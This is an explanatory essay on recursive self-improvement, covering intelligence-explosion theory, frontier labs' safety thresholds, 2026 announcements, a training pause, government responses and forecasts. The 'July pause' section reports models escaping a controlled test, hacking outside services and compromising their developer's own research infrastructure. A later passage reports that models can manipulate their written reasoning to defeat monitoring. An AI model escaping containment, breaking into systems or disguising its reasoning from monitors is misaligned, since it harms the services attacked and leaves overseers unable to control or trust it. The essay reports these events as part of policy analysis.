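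In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about rates of return. If an AI invests its thinking in making itself better at thinking, how much more thinking does it get back? He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Its growth rate depended as much on the delay in the loop as on the return, k. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without that delay the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

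Yudkowsky then sketches three possibilities for AI. With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. For example, if w units of work yield only log(w) units of improvement, then in base 10 a thousand units yield 3. Adding those 3 to the original thousand raises the yield only to 3.0013, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. With k well above 1 and short delays, the first AI to reach that point pulls away from everyone else.

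His argument for the third case comes largely from evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved greatly without needing exponentially more evolutionary time for each step. People have since invented farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to make their own brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could. Yudkowsky says the uranium is only an illustration. Fermi could calculate in advance when his pile would go critical because he understood neutrons, and nobody understood thinking nearly so well. Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

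The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote the same problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As an AI gets smarter, it contributes more of the effort, so optimisation power grows. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether recalcitrance grows faster.

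Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, so the ratio helps organise the question more than it answers it. Past trends don't settle it either. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that costs in many industries fall as cumulative production rises, so fast progress in computing may just reflect a lot of production and effort. In other cases, returns diminish as effort accumulates.

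### Hanson: many parts and many actors

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted that growth could be very fast, but not that it would happen inside one machine. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many modest innovations in different parts of a system, made by many actors who trade with and copy one another, so a single project has little chance of outrunning all the others combined.

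Yudkowsky restated this view in a 2013 paper, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the restatement as fair. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, in a world already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they learn. On this view, one AI would be a tiny addition to more than seven billion people, so for some time most improvements to AI would come from the wider economy. Hanson has predicted that, with machine labour, the world economy would double every one to twelve months, but growth would be spread across the economy and people would have some time to react.

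Yudkowsky answered that the growth record comes from a world in which inventors' brains stayed the same. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts from the debate, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, or could use sealed ones from ten years ahead. He thought Moore's law would change far less in either case than a strong feedback loop would imply. Computers help to design computers, but people do most of the work, and their brains don't get faster. An AI that improved its own thinking would remove that limit.

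This is a fair reply to forecasts based on past growth, but a weaker one to Hanson's point about many parts. An AI that thinks faster still depends on chip factories, experiments and other people's discoveries, and the Intel example itself shows that speeding up one component can help very little. Much therefore depends on how many of the important parts a single project can control.

### Chollet: environment and friction

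François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked the concept of intelligence that the argument uses. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay, which describes intelligence as "situational", with the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his view, the current limit on human intelligence is the environment, and most of that intelligence is stored outside our heads, in civilisation, so a better brain or program would not get far on its own. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence, which has changed little over human history, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with technology, which has grown enormously.

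Chollet also argues that friction keeps self-improvement from accelerating. His example is science, which already improves itself because its discoveries provide tools for further discoveries. But as a field grows, its remaining problems get harder, its researchers spend more effort keeping up with one another, and bottlenecks appear elsewhere. He concludes that growing effort produces roughly linear progress, and Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects the same steady pace when AI contributes.

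Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded as the Singularity Institute. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its holder almost supernatural control over the world. Yudkowsky called that a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He also observed that programs had recently improved very quickly at the board game Go without anything like a seed AI, so fast gains in one system were possible even without recursion.

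The chimpanzee comparison shows that differences between brains can matter a great deal, but it leaves the role of the environment mostly unexplained, since humans needed many thousands of years of accumulated culture to get so far ahead. A better answer is that an AI can start with existing human culture. Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a machine able to read English could learn very rapidly from the world's databases, and language models now train on much of what humans have written. But text doesn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

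The friction argument has better evidence behind it, often from computer chess. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) charted chess programs' Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. But Ord points out that the line is straight only because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. The same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned of this problem: for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

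So Chollet's claim that progress is linear doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. But the chess record does show that steady gains on one natural scale took exponentially growing inputs. In science, the growing inputs have been people and money. If AI systems become the researchers, each gain in AI might provide some of the extra effort needed for the next, but the historical record can't show whether it would provide enough.

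Researchers still disagree in similar ways. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

### From source code to trained networks

Seed AI and the Gödel machine both involve a single program that reads its own source code, finds a better version and installs it. This design made sense while many people expected intelligence to come from well-designed code. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and Chalmers also saw software as the main bottleneck. If they were right, one good insight could make a program far more capable on the same computer. Yudkowsky's fast scenario from 2013 starts with an AI that rewrites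 its software or gets hold of more servers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

Some earlier writers came closer to what happened. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that such machines would design the later ones. Solomonoff modeled a community of thousands of artificial researchers. He also foresaw that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but cheap to copy, as language models are.

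By 2023, the most capable AI systems were trained neural networks, whose abilities depended on billions of weights that no programmer had written. Yudkowsky had expected designed AIs to be easier to improve than brains, which he described as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code". A trained network turned out to be rather like a brain in this respect. Developers can copy its weights exactly and change any of them, which nobody can do with neurons, but they can't read the weights to find the edit that would make the network a better researcher. Substantial improvements usually require another round of training.

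This makes the loop depend on a large computing cluster. An AI might rewrite a training script in a minute and then wait weeks for the run to finish. Like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, the wait slows growth even if the return on each round is good.

It also means that the thing improving itself is now a company, with its researchers, many copies of a model, data and chips, rather than one program. Hanson was right that progress would come from many parts, but a few companies now hold many of those parts and need not share their gains as freely as he expected. Good's missing premise then has to hold for each part that could limit the rest. If AI lets researchers write experiment code ten times faster while training runs take as long as before, the company will mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

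## How AI companies and governments took up the idea, 2024 to 2026

AI companies first addressed RSI in their safety policies, where they treated models' skill at AI research as a danger to test for. In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for building it.

### A danger with thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks cover the ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also cover the ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up research could bring the other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Each company set a lower and a higher threshold for this ability, which the table shows as they stood in 2025.

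| Framework | Lower threshold, and what it triggers | Higher threshold, and what it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | AI can fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Anthropic must guard the weights against theft and argue in writing that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. | Two years of average progress happen in one. Anthropic must guard the weights against stronger attackers. |
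| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | AI helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI must tighten security. | AI research is fully automated, or model generations keep arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI must halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress much faster than its historical rate. Google must tighten security and review the risks of wide use, including use inside the company. | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google must tighten security further and review the risks again. |

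Anthropic measured its higher threshold in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of that growth in a single year would multiply effective compute by 35², or a little over 1,000.

The thresholds measure how much of a job AI can do or how fast the field is moving, not whether a machine edits its own code. A company could pass several of them while people still chose every experiment. OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "recursively self improving" to mean fully automated AI research. So by early 2025 the meaning of recursive self-improvement had already moved some way from the seed AI of 2001, a program that rewrites itself, towards the share of a company's work that AI can do.

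The lower thresholds mostly trigger stronger security. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) likewise recommended that companies protect their critical software from theft, by people or by AI systems, once rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. Security makes sense if the worry is that someone will steal the model and start their own self-improvement loop, but it does much less to limit a well-secured company that runs the loop itself as fast as it can. Anthropic's written argument and Google's review of internal use address that problem more directly, though in both cases the company judges its own work.

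The frameworks have kept changing. Anthropic's third version, released in February 2026, widened the research threshold to cover AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams in several sensitive fields, including AI. It also dropped the company's earlier promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

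OpenAI has for the first time rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "High" for AI self-improvement, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. "High" is OpenAI's lower threshold, which under the 2025 wording requires tighter security but no halt. At Anthropic, the evaluator METR estimated in November that benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. Anthropic's higher threshold of 2025 uses the same ratio but applies it to effective compute, so the estimate doesn't establish that the threshold has been met.

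### A goal with dates

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced deadlines of September 2026 for an AI system that could work at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). By March 2026 the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the aim as "a whole research lab in a data center", and the company was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to reach it.

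OpenAI's targets are less precise than the job titles suggest. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't say how many such tasks the system must complete, or how reliably. Its description of the 2028 researcher is even vaguer, saying that the system should "work under human supervision" and enable iterative improvements. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Neither description amounts to full RSI as Anthropic defines it, since people would still supervise. But an AI that chooses its own questions would take over part of the work that people at these companies have so far kept for themselves.

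The targets are in tension with the thresholds. OpenAI was now promising, by a certain month, an assistant that could do days of a researcher's work, which is close to what its own framework lists as a reason for stronger safeguards. A company can aim for a dangerous ability and also prepare for it, but the same people then have a deadline for reaching the threshold and the job of deciding what counts as crossing it.

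Outsiders had little evidence to check any of this against. In July 2025, three months before Altman's announcement, Toner and colleagues gathered experts, who disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues still concluded in January 2026 that automated AI research was a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and warranted preparation. They found existing benchmarks inadequate for measuring or forecasting it, and said the public's evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They asked for well-designed transparency rules, but warned that better data might not settle the disagreement, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same numbers differently.

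Academic researchers also took up the subject. In April 2026, ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on RSI in Rio de Janeiro. Its organisers described RSI as an engineering problem that existing systems already posed, and their examples included agents that rewrite their own code or prompts. Few such agents would meet the stricter definitions of RSI, but the broader definition gave researchers something they could build and test.

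Investors also backed companies named after the idea. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, raised 650 million dollars in 2026. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company, raised 300 million dollars in January 2026 to use AI to design better chips, which would then be used to train better AI. Each round of this loop would be slow because the chips have to be manufactured. The funding shows that investors think automated research could be valuable, but it provides very little evidence about whether the gains would compound.

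### Asking for a way to stop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said full recursive self-improvement could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It said that slowing the technology down would probably be good if this could be done effectively, and that Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way outsiders could verify.

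A pause would require several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. Someone would have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic compares this with arms control and thinks AI is the harder case, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment that has many ordinary purposes. A company that cheated could also take the lead. Treaties that solved comparable problems, such as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, took decades of work on inspection and trust, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long.

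A company could pause alone right away, but Anthropic objects that this would change which company is in front without creating the wider deliberation it wants. That is plausible for a company with close rivals. It is also convenient, since it lets Anthropic support a pause in principle and carry on until others have made the arrangements for one. Anthropic did commit its institute to research verification, hold meetings with policymakers and other companies, and publish the results of those meetings, so outsiders can later check whether it followed through.

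In July, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter. It called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The next day, the newsletter writer thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

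Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say the letter claims that frontier companies "are close to fully automating AI R&D". The letter makes a weaker claim, that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and adds that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

The think tank's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out in Noahpinion, include more disclosure by AI companies. Companies would publish information about the science of AI progress, what AI can do on particular research tasks, how far they have automated their own research, and how they manage the risks, including any incidents. They would also publish the documents describing how their models should behave. Most of this would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming, which is presumably what "low-regret" means.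 Incident reports in particular would have been useful that same month.

### The July pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service where models in training run code, then restored it with many more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

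The pause did not cover all work. Some work resumed under the new controls within the two weeks, but other work stayed paused for much longer. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and had moved work on it to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

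OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models during training. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, and OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. The article also reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

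For anyone who wants to design a pause, the most informative part of the episode is what happened to the idle chips. OpenAI gives no full account of this for the July stoppage. It reports that reinforcement learning dropped sharply and that most Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. It gives better figures for the restrictions of 7 August, when Astra-class compute fell by 59.2%. Work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, and compute for those models rose by 17.2% in the following week.

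Those three numbers allow a rough calculation. Let A be the Astra-class compute before the restrictions and O the compute for all other models:

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class work was therefore about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. This evidence covers one week at one company, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" researchers switching to other models. Still, restricting one dangerous model seems to leave a company's overall research effort nearly intact. If the company uses the freed chips to develop better training methods, the next model may benefit anyway. A pause meant to slow RSI would have to limit total compute or how companies use it. OpenAI itself argues that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute that new controls free up.

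A security breach set off the pause, and a suspected ability to carry out cyberattacks prolonged it, so it also had little to do with RSI thresholds. It shows that a leading company will stop part of its training after its models have done something alarming. No company has yet publicly faced the harder test of whether it would stop because research was going too fast, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

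### The intern arrives

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time, and that it was making strong progress toward the March 2028 target. Its agents were by then doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation. eWeek pointed out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

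In the same post, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know a safe way to reach "aligned, full RSI", where "aligned" means that the systems would reliably act as people intend. It adds that its reasons for building research AI don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI, and that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. It doesn't explain what a democratic choice would look like, or what it would do if the public decided after March 2028.

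Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day, and Kahn reports its main points. Developers often check on a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki warned that this is becoming less dependable because advanced models can manipulate what they write, and some can finish complicated tasks without writing out any reasoning. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit overall progress, and wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

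As Kahn notes, the two parts of Pachocki's remedy are in tension. His strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. But he also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become "commonplace" until companies share safety standards, and he wants the existing frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. The two parts can be compatible if defensive uses come first and everything else waits. OpenAI gave safety work priority when it moved projects to its new secure systems in August. But a model that is good at defending networks is usually good at attacking them too, so it isn't clear that anyone could build the defensive ability alone.

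### Disclosure or advertising

By then some observers had grown tired of the acronym RSI. In May, TechCrunch had declared RSI the new AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and companies raised large sums on the prospect of it without agreeing on a definition. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) also compared RSI to AGI on the day of OpenAI's announcement, remarking that the company's post "doesn't even bother to expand the acronym".

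*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) tied talk of an intelligence explosion to the investment boom. It was published in the week that Anthropic was due to go public, with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had commissioned the METR assessment that estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors copy its methods, so readers can't check the estimate against that evidence.

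The companies give other reasons for talking about RSI. OpenAI says it wants an informed public debate, a norm of disclosure and shared ways of measuring research automation. It also wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Anthropic argues that people outside the companies should help decide what to do while there is still time.

These motives don't exclude each other. A company can believe its own warnings and also know that they make its product sound powerful. But some of the disclosures are embarrassing or expensive, which counts against the purely cynical reading. One company disclosed that its agents had broken into its own research systems, which no marketing department would choose to announce. The more hopeful claims deserve less credit, because the companies define the milestone, measure it and announce the result. OpenAI, for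 example, defined its intern milestone so loosely that an outsider could hardly have shown that the company missed it.

RSI is a vague term. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defined it for a general audience as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". The supporting evidence included an OpenAI employee's account of AI systems running experiments "as directed by humans". That account is good evidence of automation, but a reader could easily take it as evidence of RSI as Scribner defined it. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that safety rules must distinguish routine AI development from true RSI before they can specify which set-ups need stronger safeguards.

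### Governments join in

Political leaders began to use the idea in September, when several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, had already responded to Anthropic's June essay with *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks* (2026). In reply to the joint statement, it said that governments and the public must press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". The Institute evidently regarded RSI as a practice that already existed and came in degrees, since it called for limits on its use.

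Britain took the subject furthest. On 22 September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised work on AI standards at the United Nations. The government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, then published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The Institute observed that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model, which is roughly what had happened at OpenAI in July. Tests just before release come too late for that kind of risk. The Institute said it was not imposing requirements, but offered to work out good practices with the companies. Some of those practices might later become formal standards.

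On 29 November the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published the next day. They wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The Institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also told him that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

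Much of the letter's evidence is about delegation. It cites OpenAI's figures on how much agents work, and Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures, which the companies supplied, show a large increase in the work people hand over to AI. But the remaining work could be the hardest to hand over, so the trend can't be used to predict when human involvement will end. The AI Security Institute's technical primer, published alongside the letter, is more careful on this point than most of the coverage, and acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The Institute's more immediate concern is that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and test safeguards, which could happen without full RSI.

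In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham describes RSI as "systems that could build themselves without human control" and warns of a "dangerous tipping point". The strict meaning thus returned to public debate at the highest level, largely because of figures about the broad meaning. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

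Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Developers would have to be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risk. The agreement would also aim to direct AI toward public benefit and keep it away from criminals. The outline doesn't limit how much research AI may do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Burnham had called two days earlier, has come closer to proposing such a limit, with a plan for what The Straits Times calls a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

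The G20 leaders are due to meet in November 2027, four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for that summit before acting.

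## Three views of where the loop leads

Whether November 2027 is soon enough for an agreement depends on how fast AI research is moving by then. Well-informed people disagree about that. Some think AI could take over the research within a few years and set off an intelligence explosion. Others expect AI to speed up research enormously, with people still directing the work. Sceptics consider AI a very useful tool but expect its gains to level off.

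### An explosion within a few years

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking an explosion seriously. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They define an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work almost at once, while new chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

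Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top people drive the biggest innovations today. If AI matched the best researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. These AI researchers would find more efficient methods, so the same chips could run more and better researchers. Even at today's pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years. The American research population took seven decades to grow that much.

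Chan and colleagues also think progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That shows that research labour matters now, but it is weaker evidence about the value of ten times more labour, because the extra researchers would have to share the same chips.

Chan and colleagues list several obstacles: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs can take three months or more. They find the evidence on these obstacles mixed and often indirect, but consistent with an explosion. If past returns to research effort held and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They concede that the productivity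 gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start this acceleration.

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. His main argument is that AI research is mostly unglamorous. Researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again, and AI is already good at much of that. New ideas as important as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) are rare, so an uncreative AI could still advance the field, though more slowly.

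Clark does not expect automated research in 2027 because he thinks it probably requires some creativity, which he says AI has not yet shown in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he says he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by 2030. He admits that current AI is worse than people at almost every job. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. His argument requires only that AI be good at AI research, because better learning methods tend to work in many fields. He imagines as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

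Patel's forecast combines claims that people can accept separately. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up from two others: that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Clark's 60% estimate covers only the automation of AI research.

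### Faster research with people still steering

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic thought the most likely future was the one in which people still set directions and judge results. Clark co-wrote that essay a month after publishing his 60% estimate. The two positions are compatible if people do this for a while and then stop, but the essay gives no date for when they would stop.

The argument for large gains is that even if AI never learns to choose good research problems, people can spend nearly all their time choosing them while AI does the rest. Each person then directs far more work. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people.

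The argument for a limit is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job gets about nine times faster. People still take as long as before to do the other 10%, so the job can't get more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. Anthropic has already run into this bottleneck. Its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

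People who expect an explosion reply that the human share will fall below a tenth. If it halves, the same AI makes the job about 17 times faster. But new human work could also replace what AI takes over. At the Georgetown workshop, Toner and colleagues discussed an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs a new contribution that AI can't yet make. Research might then move very fast and still depend on people.

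Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, supports part of this view without committing to it. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026, he imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains and 200 explore new approaches. He starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that a company's methods become about four times as efficient each year. Ten times as many researchers might conceivably raise that to forty times, but Ball thinks this unlikely because the human researchers may already be finding most of the practical gains. Automation might only double the yearly figure, or increase it by a fifth. He also doubts that AI will soon take over companies' internal arguments about which projects get chips.

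Ball nonetheless expects at least a step change in the pace of progress, and says nobody knows whether automation will bring the same kind of progress, but faster, or something entirely new.

### Useful tools and diminishing returns

Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected progress to level off while AI still fell short of people in at least some key areas. One of their reasons was that the tasks AI is taking over now may be unusually easy to describe and score. If so, rapid progress on them only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that are hard to describe and score. Participants also considered a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but each round yields too little to drive the next.

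In March 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert coined a name for a milder version of the loop in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He grants that models are becoming central to their own development, but argues that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. An agent can reduce a single error score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Each added agent also helps less, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and a few can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. This argument is persuasive when people manage the agents. It is weaker if agents learn to manage each other, although Lambert expects them to meet the same limit.

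Lambert had not changed his mind by September. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) suggests that the loop is real, but that AI may mostly keep companies' progress from slowing down as each further gain takes exponentially more resources. He says he is very uncertain, since the companies may have made breakthroughs they haven't published.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to how people read the evidence, because handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an explosion. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained, and the companies still need engineers. He expects the same in research: AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will do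 the essential, hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, expected no intelligence explosion "this decade—or maybe ever". In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra have since estimated when AI might reach a later milestone, the ability to maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty. Lee is doubtful because he has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early success suggested, and because he thinks much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. These are good reasons to expect delays in anything that needs new factories. They are weaker reasons to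 doubt an explosion in software alone, which could run on existing chips.

### Forecasts of different things

The forecasts are about different events, so their disagreement is hard to measure. Cotra gave a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Lambert's September essay quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks that people expecting an imminent explosion are right about the direction but wrong about the facts. The essay also summarises a podcast discussion between John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researchers Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill.

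| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, in Transformer | AI research fully automated | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A model can train its successor with no human involved | 30% by the end of 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, from a tentative extrapolation |
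| Schulman, in Lambert | AI researchers become ten times as productive | About two years |
| O'Neill, in Lambert | The same | Five to ten years |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ngo, in Lambert | Superintelligence | Not within eight years |
| Lee, June 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Not this decade, perhaps never |

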